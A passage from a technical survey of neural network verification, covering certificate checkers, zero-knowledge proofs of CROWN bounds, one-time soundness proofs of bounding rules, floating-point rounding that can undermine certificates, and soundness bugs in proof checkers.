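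Importing optimised slopes saved time but did not lead to any new proofs. The developers conclude that tighter results need better ranges for the hidden neurons, more splitting, or both. This is plausible, because the certificate format gives interval ranges for the values that enter a ReLU, whereas α-CROWN can compute much tighter ranges with a backward pass for each hidden neuron. Wide ranges put the upper lines far above the ReLU's graph, and changing the slopes of the lower lines cannot compensate for this.

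In another test, the checker replayed exported bounds for a classifier of 8 × 8-pixel digits with an ε of 0.02. The network classified 349 of 360 images correctly, and the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of those. It took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. But this network is a single linear layer with no ReLU, so the test doesn't cover certificates for relaxations.

Searching in Lean is slow. In a test on a neural controller, one round of searching for counterexamples and retraining took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, which simulated every 32-bit operation. So it makes sense to leave the search to a fast external program and use Lean only for checking. Work to reimplement all of α,β-CROWN in Lean is still in progress, and certificates for cutting planes are planned.

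### Proving a bound without revealing the weights

A TorchLean checker needs the network's weights, which a company may not want to publish. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its system, PANDA, proves CROWN bounds while keeping the weights and all the intermediate bounds secret. The input, ε, the property and the network's architecture are public.

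The owner of the network proceeds as follows:

1. Run CROWN with all numbers rounded to integers on a fixed scale, and keep every range, line and coefficient.
2. Publish *commitments* to the weights and to these numbers. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it.
3. For every matrix calculation in the run, prove that the committed numbers satisfy the equation.
4. For every step that is not linear, such as separating positive coefficients from negative ones, prove that the committed values appear in a public table of the function.
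5. Prove that the lines around each neuron are valid and that the final bound implies the property.

The run includes a backward pass for every hidden neuron, so the proof covers CROWN's own ranges and not just interval ranges.

For a ReLU, the owner proves that the upper line meets the graph at *l* and *u*, the same two points as in the extra rule for a Farkas checker. The lower line must pass through the origin with a slope *a* satisfying *a*(*a* − 1) = 0, so *a* is 0 or 1. Zhong and colleagues note that a different test would allow any slope between 0 and 1, as α-CROWN requires.

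Sigmoid and tanh need more points, because their graphs bend upwards on the left and downwards on the right. The gap between a line and such a curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the curve has the same slope as the line. The slopes match at no more than two points, so testing four points is enough. For example, to check that 0.75*z* + 0.1 is an upper bound for tanh between −1 and 1, we test the two ends and the points where tanh has slope 0.75, which are about −0.549 and 0.549.

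| *z* | Line | tanh(*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.65 | −0.76 |
| −0.549 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0.549 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The line is higher at all four points, so it is valid on the whole range. The lower line 0.75*z* + 0.05 would pass at both ends but fail at *z* = 0.549, where its value is only 0.46.

Secrecy complicates this test. A point outside the range does not matter, but revealing which points lie outside would reveal something about the range, and so about the weights. For an upper line *h*, PANDA therefore always tests the left point, and replaces the test at the right point *t* with

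(*u* − *t*)(*h*(*t*) − σ(*t*)) ≥ 0

where σ is the activation function. If *t* is below *u*, the first factor is positive and the line has to be on or above the curve. If *t* is above *u*, the line has to be on or below the curve at *t*. Validity does not require this, but Zhong and colleagues prove that every line CROWN chooses for these functions satisfies it.

The table shows average results on digit classifiers, with each job on a single processor core.

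| Hidden layers | Activation | Running CROWN (s) | Proving (s) | Checking (s) | Proof size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 neurons | ReLU | 0.00013 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 of 1,024 | ReLU | 0.22 | 101.6 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 3 of 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 | 226.1 | 9.6 | 17 |
| 3 of 1,024 | Sigmoid | 0.47 | 327.5 | 14.1 | 31 |
| 3 of 1,024 | Tanh | 0.46 | 333.9 | 14.3 | 32 |

The networks with three hidden layers have 2.9 million parameters, which makes them larger than any network in the published tests of Marabou's certificates, Picid's certificates or recorded search trees. None of those three checkers can handle sigmoid or tanh. PANDA confirmed every property that Zhong and colleagues tested, but these queries were easier because they tested only properties that CROWN had already proved in one pass without splitting.

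Checking a proof for the largest ReLU network takes about 22 times as long as running CROWN on it, so anyone allowed to see the weights would do better to rerun a simple, trusted version of CROWN. The proofs are meant to keep the weights secret, but the current code doesn't do this yet, because Zhong and colleagues used versions of the cryptographic methods that don't hide the secret numbers. They warn against using the code to protect a confidential model, and they expect the versions that do hide these numbers to increase proving time by only a small factor.

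They have also not shown that the rounded calculation is sound for the original network. Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, proves zonotope bounds in zero knowledge and uses interval analysis to keep the rounded result sound. But according to Zhong and colleagues, its proofs are much larger and take longer to produce.

FairProof, an earlier system, goes through the network's activity patterns one by one and does not scale. Zhong and colleagues tested it on five queries about their smallest digit classifier, which has 20 hidden neurons. Four queries had not finished after more than an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GB.

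### Proving a bounding method sound once

All these certificates add work to every query. The alternative is to prove once that a bounding method is sound for every network. Individual runs then need no certificate, as long as the program implements the method correctly.

Such a proof can treat each operation separately. A rule for bounding an operation is sound if it always produces correct bounds on the operation's output when given correct bounds on its inputs. If every rule is sound, the final bound is correct for a network of any depth, because each layer starts from correct bounds.

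*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for writing these rules. A complete description of DeepPoly takes about 20 lines, compared with thousands in the usual libraries. The description has three parts: the bounds DeepPoly keeps for each neuron and what they mean, a rule for each operation, and the order in which to process the neurons.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, then developed ProveSound, which checks such descriptions automatically. A rule has to be sound for every network, and there are infinitely many, so ProveSound builds a *symbolic network* that contains only the neurons the rule mentions. It treats their values, their bounds and the weights between them as unknowns, and assumes only that the existing bounds are correct. An automatic solver then checks whether the new bounds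 could be wrong.

For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question comes down to whether there are numbers with

*l* < 0 < *u*, *l* ≤ *z* ≤ *u* and max(0, *z*) > *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

No such numbers exist, so the line is valid for every unstable ReLU in every network. If a developer had left out a term and written *uz*/(*u* − *l*), the solver could return the counterexample *l* = −1, *u* = 1 and *z* = 1, where the line gives 0.5 but the neuron outputs 1.

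Backward substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the depth of the network. The developer has to supply a condition that holds at every step. For a lower bound in DeepPoly, the condition is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's true value. ProveSound checks that the condition holds at the start and that replacing a neuron by one of its bounds preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps. If the condition is too weak, ProveSound can fail to prove that a sound method is sound.

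The language covers weighted sums, ReLU, max pooling, products, sigmoid and tanh. It can describe linear bounds like DeepPoly's, shared unknowns like those in zonotopes, and calls to an optimisation program. Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound can prove rules correct or find bugs in them, for both existing and new methods, and that the proofs hold for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer. The 2024 version already needed only a few minutes for leading methods. The researchers call the procedure bounded verification because the number of neurons that feed into a weighted sum must stay below a limit that the user sets.

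This speed matters most to people who design new methods. For example, Singh and colleagues change DeepPoly's ReLU rule so that it refers to neurons further back in the network, which makes it faster but less precise. Without ProveSound, a developer would have to prove by hand that such a change is sound.

### What a proof of the method leaves open

ProveSound verifies the description of a method, not the programs that people run. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN uses, are too large and complicated for standard program verifiers, and that someone would first have to isolate the mathematics from the code. A proof of the bounding rules therefore covers neither the GPU code that computes the bounds nor the separate code that splits a query and tracks the parts.

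Certificates and one-time proofs catch different errors:

| Error | Replaying each run | One-time proof of the method |
|---|---|---|
| The method's formula for a line is wrong | Caught, if the checker's own rule is right | Caught |
| The code applies a correct formula wrongly | Caught, if it makes a bound too tight | Missed |
| The code loses one part of a split region | Caught | Missed |
| The code misreads the query | Caught only if the checker reads the original query itself | Missed |

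The two methods work well together because a checker is only as reliable as its rules. For example, once someone has proved the extra rule for upper lines, the checker can apply it to every neuron in every certificate. For intervals, TorchLean already proves the rules in Lean and checks each run against them.

A developer can also verify the program that issues the guarantee, which directly closes the gap between method and code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one such project, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. Verifying the program is less attractive than checking certificates for a fast-changing GPU verifier, because developers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the code it covers. A certificate checker can stay the same as long as the certificate format does.

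## Rounding errors and the code that must still be trusted

Soundness proofs for bounding methods usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits of each number, and single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24. Rounding can make a correct method produce a false bound or invalidate the certificate for a true answer.

### How rounding breaks a line or a certificate

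If a ReLU neuron's sum *z* lies between −1 and 2, the upper line of its relaxation is 2(*z* + 1)/3, which meets the graph at *z* = 2, where both equal 2. But 2/3 has no finite binary expansion, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly smaller. With that number as its slope, the line reaches only 2 − 2⁻⁵³ at *z* = 2, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ below the neuron's true output, so it is not a valid upper bound. In single precision, the nearest number to 2/3 is slightly larger, so the same line would be valid.

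A checker that calculates in double precision would miss the error. The value 2 − 2⁻⁵³ is exactly halfway between two neighbouring double-precision numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2. The checker would therefore find that the line meets the graph, whereas an exact checker would reject it.

One error of this size rarely changes an answer. But a verifier makes many, the weights of later layers can magnify them, and subtracting two large numbers can leave little except error.

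Rounding can also invalidate a Farkas vector for a leaf that is contradictory. Suppose the vector combines the equations *p* − *s* = 0 and 3*s* − *t* = 0 with multipliers 1 and 1/3 so that *s* cancels. The double-precision number nearest to 1/3 is slightly too small, so a term of about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ *s* remains. If *s* lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, this term can raise the largest value of the combined row by up to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The certificate is still valid if the row should be at most −2, but if it should be at most −10⁻¹¹, the error may stop the row from being always negative, and the checker then has to reject the leaf.

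Any vector that gives a negative result in exact arithmetic proves the contradiction, even if it differs from the one the verifier should have computed. Since every floating-point number is an exact fraction, an exact checker can use a rounded vector as it is. This helps explain why only 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed in Marabou's 2022 tests.

### Three remedies

*Outward rounding* rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, the slope becomes the next double-precision number above 2/3, and the line passes about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ above the graph at *z* = 2. The bounds get slightly looser but remain true. Ordinary processors can do this with little extra computation, but the standard GPU routines for multiplying matrices round to the nearest representable number. PyRAT uses GPUs for large networks, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs,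 in a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

A verifier can also round to the nearest floating-point number and then widen each result by the largest possible error. For a sum of *n* products, that error is roughly *nu* times the sum of the products' absolute values, where *u* is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. With 3,072 inputs, *nu* is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision and 0.0002 in single precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, where *u* is 2⁻¹¹, *nu* is 1.5, so the allowance for error is larger than the sum can be.

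Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they get longer as the network gets deeper. After seven layers of interval propagation, a bound can need more than 400 binary digits. Checking a Farkas vector is easier because each term is the product of only a multiplier, a coefficient and a bound, however deep the network is.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, by Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, shows how slow exact arithmetic can be. Tobler and colleagues had built and formally verified a certifier that uses exact fractions to bound how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. This took tens of hours for the first layer of a photograph classifier with 3,072 inputs. Murray did the largest multiplications in double precision and added a proven allowance for rounding. The calculation for the whole network then took 19.5 seconds, and its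 bounds agreed with the exact ones to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹.

*Repair* uses exact arithmetic only where the fast calculation fails, as Isac and colleagues did when they passed rejected leaves to cvc5. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) suggests that this could work well for other solvers. It examined SCIP, which solves mixed-integer programs like those in the APTP checker. Nearly all of SCIP's decisions were correct in exact arithmetic, even on numerically difficult problems. For problems with a solution, typically fewer than ten parts of the search needed further work. This figure may not apply directly to valid UNSAT leaves, which have no solution.

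SCIP can now solve such programs exactly. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced a mode that allows no numerical tolerance and writes a certificate in the VIPR format. To save time, this mode replaces many exact calculations with floating-point ones that round in a safe direction. In principle, the APTP checker could use it instead of Gurobi and obtain a certificate for every leaf, though nobody appears to have tested this. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) found that writing and checking certificates added noticeable time but had little effect on which problems an earlier exact version of SCIP could solve. That version had to switch off its initial simplification step to produce certificates.

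### The verified checker for Marabou

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and it has no proof of correctness. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a verified replacement, Imarabou, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is the same one that checks certificates. Imarabou uses numbers with unlimited precision, so every addition and multiplication is exact.

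The proof has three parts:

1. If a leaf's Farkas vector gives a negative result, the equations and bounds at that leaf have no solution.
2. Every split covers all cases. Any solution of a query is also a solution of at least one of its two parts.
3. If the checker accepts the whole tree, the original equations, bounds and ReLU constraints have no common solution. This follows from the first two parts by working up from the leaves.

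Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on certificates smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per query.

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Certificates | Solving (s) | C++ checker (s) | Imandra checker (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as Marabou had taken to solve the queries, and between about 900 and 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They did not measure the two effects separately, so it is unclear how much a better data structure would help.

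They also switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas for these tests. The Imandra checker can process the lemmas, but the soundness proof does not cover them yet. This gap matters most for larger networks.

### The function and the program that runs it

Even a perfect checker only confirms a statement about a function on real numbers, whereas users run a program that rounds. For example, the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ is exactly 1, but a double-precision program that adds the numbers in this order gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. It gets the correct answer if it adds 1 last.

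Outward rounding in the verifier does not solve this problem. A verifier that adds 1 last computes a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for the exact sum. But a program that adds the numbers in the original order still outputs 0, which is outside that range.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), call a verifier *theoretically* sound if it bounds the exact output and *practically* sound if it bounds what the deployed program computes. They show that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. They tested several well-known verification methods, and the networks fooled all of them.

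If a program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier could bound the rounding error of exactly those operations. But ONNX, the usual file format for networks, doesn't fix the order, and GPU libraries may choose it according to the hardware and workload.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted the robustness results of two verifiers. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV still assume real arithmetic for the network and for their own calculations.

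Murray tested the exact certifier by Tobler and colleagues on single-precision image classifiers. For ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual values of ε, he found no certified test image with a differently classified image nearby.

Murray then altered a digit classifier by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the network's real signal. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier issued robustness certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, he found a nearby image that the network classified differently when run. Similar changes produced 204 false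 certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a photograph classifier.

Rounding is unlikely to undermine a certificate for an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, but a malicious supplier can exploit it to get an unsafe network through verification.

### Extending a certificate to the running network

A certificate over the real numbers can still cover the program if someone also bounds the difference between the program's output and the exact output. Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden and a certificate proves that the exact output never exceeds 1. If the program's output is always within 0.1 of the exact one, it never exceeds 1.1, so the property holds for the program. This bound has to hold for every allowed input, and someone has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

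Murray's own certifier follows this approach. It rejected every false certificate he had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual ε. He compared it with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that can account for rounding in the network. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each method proved robust, first for exact arithmetic and then for a single-precision network.

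| Images | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, single precision | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Clothing | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| Photographs | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

The single-precision figures for DeepPoly are generous because Murray's version of the analysis leaves out some of the rounding. GPUPoly's own single-precision mode proved at most 0.02% on four of the five networks. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every product, and these allowances build up through the layers. Murray's method instead subtracts one total from the final margin, and uses measurements from a double-precision run to tighten that total. The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better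 in general, since the networks were trained to suit Murray's method and the two tools used different definitions of a nearby image. In double precision, neither tool lost any results when rounding was taken into account.

### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers analyse the actual program, including its order of operations, number formats and library functions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rounding error that real-valued verification would miss. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), never decreases as *x* increases. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives about 0.9374999.

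On average, eight software verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of 912 C programs and wrong answers for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC gave the most correct ones, 162. On two sets of small networks from the verification competition, the tools solved an average of 3% of the programs in one set and 0% in the other.

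When those networks were translated into C, Manino and colleagues could not reproduce any of the counterexamples for two of the 208 properties with a known violation. A counterexample can therefore depend on the implementation as well.

### How the competition handles borderline counterexamples

The 2026 competition allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs because it has to judge claims about exact functions by running a program that rounds. If outputs of 1.5 and above are forbidden and the organisers' reference run of a tool's counterexample produces 1.49995, the tool's own run may have produced 1.5. The tool keeps its points for this reason, but its counterexample does not count against UNSAT answers.

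Conversely, a correct proof about the real-valued network could lose points if the reference run produces 1.5 when the exact output is 1.4999999. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is rounded. Using a fixed software version makes the verdict repeatable, but a different implementation could still produce a different one.

### Checkers have bugs too

A checker is smaller than a verifier, but it can still be incorrect. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) gives simple certificates for which viprchk, the standard checker for the VIPR format, returns wrong or ambiguous answers. The format allows such certificates, although an established solver is unlikely to produce them.

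*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three checkers for Boolean satisfiability proofs. The study did not test neural network verifiers or their certificates.

- lrat-check accepts a final step that claims a contradiction even if the earlier steps it cites do not produce one.
- lrat-trim accepts a proof that treats a clause that is always true as if it forced a particular value.
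- drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, so it takes "−010" to mean −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10, written in this way, to be false, it sees a contradiction where there is none.

Each defect lets a checker accept a proof that a formula has no solution when the formula does have one. Philipp also found that a solver, Sundance, ignores some commands in its input file and can write a valid proof about a different problem. Even a correct checker accepts that proof unless it reads the original input itself.

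Philipp had AI agents build verified proof checkers to replace existing ones. For most proof formats, the agents wrote one checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in the programming language Rust, each with its own proof of soundness. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. On Boolean proofs, the Rust checker was as fast as the best unverified checker on one processor thread and faster on eight. This suggests that verification need not make a checker as slow as Imandra's, although Boolean proofs need no arithmetic on long fractions.

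In a test with deliberate attacks, the verified checker for Boolean proofs rejected every false proof, but the code around it had weaknesses. One altered version passed verification but printed "verified" for a proof it had rejected, because the soundness proof did not cover the code that prints the result. Philipp fixed this by blocking changes to that code.

### What remains in the trusted base

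Suppose Marabou had a fast, verified checker that covered every step of its search. Users who want to rely on an accepted certificate would still have to trust:

- *The specification.* The allowed inputs and forbidden outputs have to express what the user meant.
- *The network file and its parser.* If the parser swaps two weights, the certificate can be valid for the wrong network. TorchLean likewise assumes that its import of networks and properties is correct.
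- *The encoding.* The Imandra proof starts from equations and bounds, so it does not show that they describe the network. Marabou's preprocessing also happens before the part that the certificate covers.
- *Any external solver that the checker calls,* such as Gurobi in the APTP checker.
- *The tools behind the checker.* These include the theorem prover, the compiler and the code that prints the verdict.
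- *The deployed program.* Its precision, order of operations and libraries can all change the output, unless someone has bounded the effect.
- *The hardware* that runs the checker and the network.
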